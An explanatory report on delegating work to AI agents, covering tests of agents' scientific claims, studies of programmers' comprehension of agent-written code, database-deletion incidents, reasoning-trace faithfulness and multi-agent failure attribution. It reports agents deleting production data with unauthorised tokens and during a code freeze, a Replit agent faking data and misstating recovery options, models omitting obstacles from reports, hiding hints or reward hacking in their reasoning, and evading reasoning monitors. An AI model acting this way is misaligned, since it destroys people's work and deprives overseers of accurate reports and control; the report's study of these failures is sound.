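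Eulig (2026), in *Position*, describes a physics example in which coding agents worked with a simulated light detector and looked for a way to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light arrives. In 7 of 28 runs, the agent reached a result that looked right but either defended it with physics that its own data contradicted or claimed that it held more widely than the agent had tested. Three agents made the same mistake. They measured early light as a share of each event's own duration, and took the higher share for electrons to mean that electrons produced the sharper first burst. In fact, muons produced the sharper burst in the first nanosecond. The agents' measure separated the particles well at 10 metres (0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons), but by 25 metres both were at 0.51. A wrong method can work in one setting and fail in another, just as the fly that matched the group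 in one experiment may not match it in the next.

Comparing an agent's claims with its own results doesn't reliably show whether those results are faithful to the scientific target. *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended scientific analysis, tested agents on 100 cases. Their claims agreed with their results 91.8% of the time when the results were faithful and 91.0% when they were not.

### Would a better test have caught it?

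The fault was arguably in the laboratory's test, since an agent that skipped each fly's averages would have failed if the benchmark had also asked for them. The team could have written such a test because it already knew the method.

Sometimes a tester can write a useful test with less knowledge. In the invented example, the tester could delete fly C and run the agent again. The correct average change would stay at about 4.0, but an agent that relied on a single fly would have to report +12.0, −2.0 or +2.1. The tester only needs to know that a group average shouldn't depend so heavily on one fly.

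Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested agents by editing data in a similar way. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question they prepared versions of the data in which the evidence for the answer was intact, missing or reversed. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models scored 95% on the original data and 83% with no data at all. They answered correctly and also responded properly to both the missing and the reversed evidence only 41% of the time. In one run the researchers had deleted the gene that was the correct answer. The agent noticed that the gene was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and got full marks.

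But this kind of test requires somebody to know what the edited data should show. Zhang and Li chose a reference calculation for each question in advance, and such a calculation could settle only 22 of the 193 questions in the original benchmark. They dropped four of those because the data did not support the official answer.

Tests that compare an agent's output with an expert's can also reject good work. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) asked agents to redo analyses from published biology studies and compared the resulting files with the originals. They had to specify the method in every prompt, because an agent that chose a valid alternative might otherwise have scored low. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate invalid shortcuts from unfamiliar but legitimate solutions to science and mathematics problems. They needed experts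 with doctorates to label 300 solutions, and the automatic judge they then built found only 61% of the shortcuts the experts had identified.

How much a tester must know therefore depends on the test. Checking intermediate results requires knowing the method, or at least which results any valid method would produce. Checking a general property requires less knowledge. Eulig could expose claims that went too far by trying them under conditions the agent had not tested, and for that he needed to know only the claim. To catch the other faulty explanations, he had to recompute the data with a measure he already knew to be correct. A principal who delegates the choice of method may not have such a measure, and will then need someone who understands the field to examine the agent's work.

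## Programmers questioned about code that AI wrote for them

Programmers should be better able than most people who delegate work to AI agents to explain what the agent did, because they can read the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a small web game with help from AI, then asked each student twelve questions about the code they had just handed in. Students who had used an agent handed in better games than students who had written most of the code themselves, but knew much less about their code.

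The game was a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, in which players place two marks per turn and win by filling a row or column. The researchers randomly gave each student either an agent or a chatbot, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent edited the student's files directly, and the student could accept or reject its edits. The chatbot couldn't see the files and offered only a few lines of generic code at a time, so its users had to write the game themselves or adapt what it gave them. Students had up to 50 minutes, and nobody told them they would be questioned afterwards.

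Another language model then wrote questions about each student's own code. Students answered without looking at their files, apart from the snippets in the questions. The last column of the table gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
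| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Agent users recognised their own snippets 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each question type had three questions, so the overall averages come to about 67% for agent users and 84% for the other group. The groups differed most on JavaScript, which runs the game's logic, where agent users scored 64% and the other group 95%.

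They did equally well at predicting what a change would do. Balepur and colleagues think these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent learn how the website behaves even if they don't learn the code. If the second explanation is right, an agent user could tell a customer what the game does but would struggle to explain to another programmer how the code works.

Agent users scored significantly lower than chatbot users even when the researchers took the quality of the first game into account. This adjustment matters because chatbot users finished less of the game, so they might have faced easier questions. The quality of someone's game hardly helped to predict their comprehension.

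### Adding to the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured marks and a reset button. This time everyone had the chatbot. Students who had used the agent did slightly better on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. But among students whose first games were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting from a more complete game helped the agent users by about 18 percentage points and weaker comprehension set them back by about 20, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The second figure is less certain than the quiz results because the researchers could randomly assign the assistants but could not randomly assign comprehension. Students who understood their code well may have differed in other ways that also helped them extend it.

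Some habits were associated with better comprehension. The seven students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78%, while the six who accepted edits simply by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. The file-by-file group had also done better on a background quiz, but the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for that. The nine students who restated the requirements in programming terms averaged 74%, compared with 65% for the 25 who pasted them in (some students did both). Students whose scripts were shorter and had fewer comments also tended to score higher. Asking the agent to explain the whole project was not associated with higher scores, and the six students who tried it averaged 64%. Even the file-by-file group averaged less than the chatbot users.

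The agent users knew roughly how little they understood, but they still preferred the agent. Students' ratings of their own understanding broadly matched their scores, and one agent user wrote, "I didn't have to think at all."

### Taking part while the code is written

The gap was smaller in an experiment where a chat model wrote code but people had to put it to use themselves. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers short tasks in the programming language Java, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with the chat model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in both of the participant's solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task. A typical error turned a plus into a minus or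 changed a number by one.

| Code | Errors found | Time spent searching | Estimated time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Produced with the chat model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

Participants therefore knew the code they had produced with the model less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a stranger's unseen code. The comparison with the stranger's code is slightly uneven because that code contained five errors and the other solutions contained four.

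Oertel and colleagues think writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them into the program gives people a partial understanding. The model was also weak enough to keep participants involved. In the researchers' ten trial runs, it never solved one of the three tasks on the first attempt when given only the description. Five participants said their own mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for the planted errors. Participants who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the model's code took longer to find each error.

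In Balepur's experiment, by contrast, the agent also fitted the code in. This probably explains some of the difference between the two results, but nobody has compared an agent with this kind of chat model using the same tasks and questions. Finding an error with the code on the screen is also a different skill from recognising a snippet from memory. Memory helped in both experiments, though. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own work, and for 34% of those they found in the model's code.

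Participants finished these tasks faster with the model but missed more errors. Programming took them about 14 and a half minutes with the model and almost 25 without it, while searching for errors took only 30 seconds longer with it. In real software, though, one missed error can take up far more time than the ten minutes they saved. Ten participants admitted to checking the model's code only superficially, including one who said, "Tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

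### Checking the app and not the code

People who work with an agent also look at the code less often. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded 11 students in two 20-minute sessions each, one with a chat assistant and one with an agent. The students worked once on a project of their own and once on an application they had never seen. The researchers noted what each student checked between each prompt and the next.

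Students using the chat assistant read code in 73% of these stretches on their own projects and in 62% on the unfamiliar application. Students using the agent did so in 29% and 34%. They more often checked the running app instead, in 83% of stretches compared with 47% for the chat assistant. Their most common routine was to write a prompt and go straight to the app without reading the code or the agent's description of its changes.

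Schutz and colleagues didn't measure comprehension, but their observations fit Balepur's quiz results. Somebody who keeps trying out an app will learn what it does, and the agent users in the quiz could still answer questions about that. Like the biology laboratory's tolerance test, trying out the app checks only the output.

The students also wore an EEG headset, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Its readings suggested more mental effort with the agent than with the chat assistant, even though the agent did more of the work. This evidence is weak because the headset was noisier than laboratory equipment and one combination of tool and project had usable EEG recordings from only three people. The figures on reading code come from screen recordings, so they don't depend on the headset, but 11 students is still a very small sample.

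### Learning something new with AI

A programmer can only explain an agent's code if they know the tools it uses. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), developers used an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on it without help. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without (*d* = 0.74), with the largest gap on questions about debugging. Those who had AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not significant.

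Part of this result may also be because the group with AI had fewer errors to learn from. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* notes that the group without AI ran into many more errors specific to the library, which apparently helped them understand how it worked.

But AI doesn't always have this effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. The review also reports trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help lowered later unaided performance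 mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. People chose how to use the AI, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

### Making people explain the code first

One way around this problem is to require an explanation from everybody. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested an "explanation gate", which blocked AI-written code until the user had explained in their own words how it worked. A second language model graded the explanation from 1 to 5 and gave the user guiding questions if the score was below 3. "I added a button so that the course goes on the list" would fail, because it only describes what the user sees. To pass, a user might explain that the app waits for the database to confirm the booking before it updates the list, so that the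 list always matches the database.

The experiment had 78 novices in three groups of 26, each building an app for choosing university courses. One group worked without AI, another used it freely, and the third had to get past the gate. Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and broke each app so that it no longer waited for the database. A course would appear on the user's list but vanish when they reloaded the page. The novices had 30 minutes to find and repair the fault.

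| Group | Average time to build the app | App's test score | Failed to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 min | 65% | 31% |
| AI without the gate | 48 min | 92% | 77% |
| AI with the gate | 65 min | 89% | 39% |

The gate added about 16 minutes and roughly halved the failure rate. Most of its users found it annoying at first, and on average they needed 2.4 attempts to get an explanation accepted. Six people who used AI without the gate also managed to repair the app. According to their logs, they had asked for explanations about four times per session without being required to, while those who failed had hardly ever asked. Sankaranarayanan describes the first group as treating the AI as a consultant and the second as treating it as a contractor.

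The gate may not work as well for other faults. Its standard question asked how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the app keeps while it runs, and the planted fault was in one of these updates, so the gate's users had in effect practised for the test. A fairer trial would plant several faults, most of them in places the gate had never asked about. Sankaranarayanan also concedes that being slowed down may itself have helped, whatever people wrote in the box.

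Companies already sell gentler aids. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming by prompt, Claude Code has one mode that adds short explanations as it works and another that leaves small pieces of the program for the user to write. ChatGPT's study mode asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The review found no evaluation of whether any of these closes the gap in comprehension. Leaving pieces for the user seems the most promising, since people in the experiments consistently learned most from code they had worked on themselves. Some of the developers Oertel and colleagues interviewed did something similar without special software by asking the model for only a little code at a time.

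### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

Programmers have talked about debt since 1992, when Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to borrowing money, because it saves time now but adds work later. Newer terms apply his comparison to people's understanding. According to Oertel and colleagues, Kosmyna and colleagues introduced "cognitive debt" in a 2025 EEG study of people writing essays with ChatGPT, using it to mean a decline in a person's own mental engagement. Margaret-Anne Storey uses the same term for a software team's loss of shared understanding of its system. In a study of 621 student diaries, Ahmad uses the term "comprehension debt" and describes habits such as accepting code as a black box.

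Oertel and colleagues define individual cognitive debt as understanding a system too little for the task you now have to do with it. A programmer may know enough about an invoice calculator to change its wording but not enough to explain why one customer was overcharged.

A team's debt can be smaller than the sum of its members' debts. Ten programmers might each understand only a different tenth of a system, but the team could still answer any question about it if its members know whom to ask. If one of them leaves, the team loses a tenth of its understanding, although the other nine know as much as before. If an agent wrote that part, perhaps nobody ever understood it. The experiments described here all tested people individually, so they did not directly measure team debt.

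Sankaranarayanan prefers the term "epistemic debt" and measures it by subtracting the percentage of people who could repair their app from the apps' average test score. The result is 69 points for AI without the gate (92.4 − 23.1) and 28 with it (89.1 − 61.5). Because the calculation combines a score for apps with a success rate for a group of people, it can't be used to measure an individual programmer's debt.

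### How far the results carry over to paid work

The tasks in these experiments were tiny, such as a game that fits in three files or a single Java method, compared with a payment system that dozens of people have worked on for ten years. Several of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed expected the gap to widen as programs grow. That seems likely, though even without AI, a programmer on a large system usually hasn't written most of its code.

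Most participants were students. In Balepur's experiment, the students who knew more about web programming understood their code better, whichever assistant they had, so professionals may do better in absolute terms. But Dhanorkar and colleagues found in interviews with developers that experience doesn't guarantee careful reading.

Motivation may matter more than experience. Only 16% of participants in Balepur's experiment expected to have to extend or change their code. In experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, cited by Oertel and colleagues, people who stored information outside their heads did worse on a surprise memory test, but did almost as well as others if they knew the test was coming. A programmer who knows that a customer or a regulator will ask questions may read the agent's code more closely than a student working for course credit.

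The participants also answered within an hour or two of writing the code, when people who wrote it themselves still remembered it well. Those people will forget much of it too, so the gap might be smaller after six months. But it might also grow. *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a study at UNSW in Australia in which students who used AI scored higher but retained less.

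Finally, models have improved a lot since GPT-4.1 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Sankaranarayanan used. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so its users have fewer reasons to open the code. But Oertel and colleagues point out that better code might also be closer to what developers expect, and so easier to follow.

Evidence from companies is thinner. In October 2026 InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* reported that coding agents had sped up the writing of code but moved the bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells recordings of running programs to help AI agents find the causes of faults. Undo profits if companies believe that debugging is the new bottleneck. The experiments make the finding plausible, but it adds little to them.

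The code itself may be good. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment by Borg and colleagues in which developers new to the code changed programs that others had written with or without AI. The researchers found no systematic disadvantage to working on the code written with AI. This doesn't conflict with the other results, because a newcomer has to work out any code from scratch. Delegation takes away the advantage the original programmer would otherwise have had over the newcomer.

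### If an agent can maintain the code

Many programmers would reply that people don't need to understand an agent's code if the agent can find the fault, repair it and add the next feature. They would argue that hardly anybody reads the machine code a compiler produces from their program, and software is no worse for it. One student in Balepur's experiment asked what the point of learning all this was "when the AI can build it out for you".

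The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks, because a compiler translates a precise program by fixed rules, while an agent has to infer much of what its user meant and may infer something different next time. But the reply depends on how often agents get stuck, not on this comparison, and that rate is changing quickly.

In *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) gave six agents thousands of artificial programming tasks. The agents were almost perfect on most kinds of task, even when they had to edit 200 functions, because they wrote small scripts to search and edit the code. They did much worse when they had to compare two long pieces of code, merge the shared parts and keep every difference. They relied too much on names and had trouble with single-line differences. So in 2026 agents could still fail at tasks that require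 close understanding, which are also the tasks where a person who has not read the code can help least. Newer models have since come out and may do better.

At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People may not have understood all of those changes, since someone can steer an agent by describing what the app should do, as the students in the EEG study did.

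A year-long trial on real software could settle much of this. A company could let agents maintain a number of similar systems and, for a random half, require a named person to pass regular quizzes on the code. It would then compare how often the systems in each half failed, how long repairs took, and what happened when the agents got stuck. If the quizzes made no difference, the reply would be right for that kind of software. The answer may well depend on the stakes. *Vibe Coding* describes how Amazon required two people to review changes to about 335 critical systems for 90 days, which is a sensible use of scarce human attention.

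Even if software were maintained perfectly, someone would still have to answer for it. The Linux kernel project accepts contributions made with AI but requires a person, not an agent, to sign them off. The person responsible for a program doesn't need to remember its code, since they could ask an agent why it charged a customer twice and pass on the answer. None of the experiments tested whether people can explain code this way. The participants in Balepur's quiz couldn't look at their files, and the novices with the broken app could no longer use AI. A more realistic test would let people consult both the code and an agent before they explained a decision to an outsider. The researchers would put a false statement into some of the agent's answers and count how often people repeated it.

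## A deleted database and the agent's own account of it

People who don't know why an agent did something can ask it, and they will nearly always get a fluent answer. In April 2026, Jer Crane asked an agent why it had deleted the live database of his company, PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. He published the reply in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Some of the reply was accurate, but nobody could test other parts, and it left out most of what had made the deletion possible.

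### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it found a login credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. Deleting the volume required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data.

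The agent sent Railway a single request with the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's system required no confirmation. The volume held the live production database and its backups, and both were gone nine seconds later. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

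When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it produced what he calls a confession. Its main statements need different kinds of evidence:

| The agent's statement | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The conversation (Crane agrees) |
| It had not read Railway's documentation | A trace of the pages and files it opened |
| It had broken a rule against destructive commands | The text of the rule |
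| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | A note of the guess from before the deletion, if it wrote one |

The rule doesn't cover the deletion as clearly as the agent's confession suggests. As the agent quoted it, the rule forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. It doesn't mention databases. The agent argued afterwards that deleting a database is far worse than anything the rule names, which is sensible but doesn't show that the rule played any part in its choice at the time. The reply also opens by quoting an instruction never to guess, then gives guessing as the agent's first fault. The agent may have guessed, but it could also have said so because it had just quoted that instruction.

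The confession doesn't mention the token. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The agent also used an older route into Railway's system that deleted volumes immediately, whereas anyone who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the older route, which will help whether an agent guesses, misreads something or follows a bad instruction.

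Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about some of this, and each has a reason to stress the other company's part. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that Crane could have used, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that his newest usable backup was three months old, but Railway kept separate copies elsewhere and had recovered the data by 27 April, as Tom's Hardware reported. People's accounts of an incident can be wrong too, but somebody could check these claims against token settings and stored copies.

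### What Replit's agent got wrong about recovery

Nine months earlier, an agent gave a customer a false answer that could have led him to lose his data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period with no changes allowed, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent had also been told to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the agent admitted when questioned that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked in response to empty queries.

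A log could show whether the agent's database queries had really come back empty, but not whether the agent had panicked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this should never have been possible. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, and began work on a mode in which the agent could only plan.

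The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked, according to his posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). As The Stack points out, Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback reverses database changes. The agent may not have had access to that guide. SaaStr reports that Replit later gave the agent mandatory access to the company's internal documentation so that it could suggest a rollback itself.

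Lemkin told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged what the agent told him about the database. He already had reason to doubt it, since by his account it had been covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. But the public evidence comes mostly from one angry customer's posts and screenshots, which show what the agent wrote after the deletion but little of the run that led up to it.

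### A sensible reason and a swapped file

An agent may also give its reason before it acts, which at least means the reason isn't an excuse invented afterwards. Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes a February 2026 case in which the agent's reason was sound but the result was still a disaster.

Grigorev, who runs online courses, was using Anthropic's Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases in the cloud. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of everything it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. Grigorev had left his state file on an old laptop. On his new laptop, Terraform's list was empty, so it began to build a second copy of everything. He stopped it and told the agent to remove only the duplicates.

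While the agent was doing that, Grigorev copied an archive from the old laptop and pointed the agent to it. When the agent unpacked it, the old state file, which listed the live system, replaced the new one. The agent then said it would use `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the duplicates and removing them with it would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the course platform, including two and a half years of students' work, and Amazon needed about a day to restore it.

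The agent's reason would have been good if the list had still contained only duplicates. To explain the deletion, somebody had to notice that the file had changed between the plan and the command. Fortune (2026) names a small setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That is true but incomplete, because the missing file alone would only have produced duplicates, and the swap put the live database on the list.

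Grigorev has also remembered the exchange differently at different times. In his post, the agent announces the command and he doesn't stop it. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls the agent complaining that deleting things one by one was boring and asking whether to run the command, and he remembers agreeing. He takes responsibility in both versions. In another case, a court or an insurer might care a great deal whether the person approved the command or merely failed to stop it, and they would need the trace to find out.

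### What an answer to "why did you do that?" is evidence of

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the text so far. In Crane's case, that text would have included the rules, the task, the agent's commands and their results, and finally his question. The model can explain the deletion roughly as a careful reader could, by going through the text and writing down a reason that fits. It has no stored list of reasons to look up.

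Crane could test how much the agent's confession adds to the text it was based on. He could give that text to another company's model, ask it to answer as if it were the agent, and compare the two replies. If the second model, which had deleted nothing, also wrote that it had guessed and broken every rule, the confession would be no better as evidence than the text itself.

How a user asks for an account also affects the answer. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Sean Goedecke notes that Lemkin even asked the agent for a grovelling letter of apology, and argues that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a really bad idea. A user who demands a confession will probably get one, in the terms people use for their own failings. In November 2026 a Claude agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor in Chicago. The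 agent blamed its own "carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. That explanation was of no use to Baude, who got the files back through Dropbox.

Agents can still help to explain an incident if people ask them about the record. Simon Willison (2025) quotes Claude's reply to a user who had lost most of the files on a Mac. Claude had read the log and picked out this command:

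```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The command deletes everything it lists without asking for confirmation, and the last item, `~/`, stands for the user's entire home folder. Anyone can see from the command that Claude was right, so it doesn't matter whether Claude has any insight into itself.

Investigators who compare several incidents can find a pattern that no single agent could report. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), investigated a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted files. Most commonly, the user had given the model full access without protections, and it had tried to make a temporary folder by redefining `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of the home folder. It then deleted the real home folder. Sottiaux calls this an honest mistake, which is as hard to test as panic, but engineers can learn what to fix from the rest of his account.

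### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers have been able to compare a model's explanation with its internal computation in a few simple cases. In March 2025 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at some of its answers. One task was to add 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another part used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

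When asked how it had done this, Claude described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers found no sign that the network had used that method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and separately learned to add by getting the answers right in training.

In a second example, Claude wrote its reasoning before the answer. The researchers asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude cannot calculate such a cosine without tools. It took the suggested 4, worked backwards to find a value that would produce it, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The real value is about 0.755, so the answer should have been 3. Someone reading the steps would have seen an ordinary calculation that agreed with the researchers' answer.

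These are small problems, and the researchers say their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Models may also have some access to their own workings. In a later study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted the pattern of activity for a particular concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, which is too rarely for people to rely on its reports.

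People also explain their own choices badly. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. So an agent's answer deserves at least as much suspicion as a person's. But investigators can rerun an agent's task with one fact changed, as the purchasing manager could with the April certificate, and they can't do that with a shopper's memory. Crane could copy his project without any real data, label the volume "production" and run the task repeatedly. If the agent deleted the volume about as often as before, its belief that only staging was at risk probably wasn't what led it to delete the volume.

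### Do reasoning traces mention the real reason?

A reasoning trace should be better evidence than a confession, because the model writes it before it acts. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested such traces in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one. The hint might be an answer key hidden in the formatting or a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very likely caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned the hint.

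Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. The traces that left the hint out were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could score highly by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

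Those models are old now. A newer approach measures how well someone reading the trace can predict what the model is doing, whether or not the model discloses it. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). They found that a monitor with access to the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers, and that longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier.

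In November 2026, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*). The model also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, which makes good results in such tests harder to trust.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

The hint experiments may make traces look worse than they are. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that when a hard task takes many steps in sequence, some of the model's actual reasoning has to appear in the text. A model of the usual kind can do only a limited number of calculations in a row before it produces the next token. To do more, it has to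 write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as a person uses paper for long division.

The evaluation organisation METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by repeating the hint experiment with hints that took some work to decode. When models could not use a hint without written reasoning, their use of it was nearly always visible in their traces. In the same year, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models could hide such reasoning from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. The GPT-6.2 result suggests that this may not last, and Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile. Developers could train models in ways that discourage them from writing down anything suspicious, or build models that do their long calculations without text.

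By this argument, a trace will explain some parts of an incident like Crane's better than others. The agent had to search through files to find a token, which took several steps and left a record. Deleting the volume took one short request. A model can choose to do that without writing down a reason, just as it can follow a hint without mentioning it, so the trace may explain the most destructive step worst.

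### Obstacles missing from the report

Crane, Lemkin and Grigorev all knew something had gone wrong, because their databases had disappeared. But a principal can't ask about a problem that has no visible effect and that the agent never mentioned. Suppose a sales manager wants the year's total from twelve monthly files and the agent can't open the one for March. If the agent reports the total for the other eleven months without mentioning that March is left out, the manager will be misled even if every number in the report is correct.

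OpenAI found faults of this kind in its own models in November 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A person who sees only an agent's reports would notice neither the better behavior nor the worse reporting.

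An omission like this is easier to fix than a false reason, because the trace usually records the obstacle. OpenAI added instructions to its programming agent Codex that substantially reduced the omissions, though people who run the same models in other tools may have to write and test such instructions themselves. A simple program could also list every file that failed to open and every command that returned an error, and attach the list to the agent's report. In the sales manager's case, March would be at the top. The list wouldn't depend on the agent's honesty, as long as the agent can't alter the log, and it would help an auditor who otherwise sees only what the agents report.

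## Finding the step that went wrong in a log of many agents

Five AI agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question, and they got it wrong. The question was which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The correct answer is Honolulu and Braintree, Massachusetts. Anyone can check that with a list of birthplaces and a map, but to find out where the agents went wrong, somebody has to go through the log.

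Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, used this log to study how people look for such mistakes. The log came from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator agent directs four others that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. The researchers interviewed five developers, who usually saved all the messages in one text file and read it afterwards. Even reading every message may not be enough. Passi and Singh, who also discuss this log, note that users often can't tell why a system changed its strategy partway through, or why it treated one agent's answer as authoritative.

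Failure attribution is the narrower task of identifying the agent and the step that caused the failure. If a program could do this reliably, a person would need to read only a small part of the log.

### The earliest decisive mistake

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task a formal definition. Let τ be the record of a run in which one agent acts at each step, and let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*. Replace it with a correct action, keep the earlier steps as they were, and let the rest of the run unfold from there. Call this new run τ<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>. The mistake is *decisive* if

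*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause.

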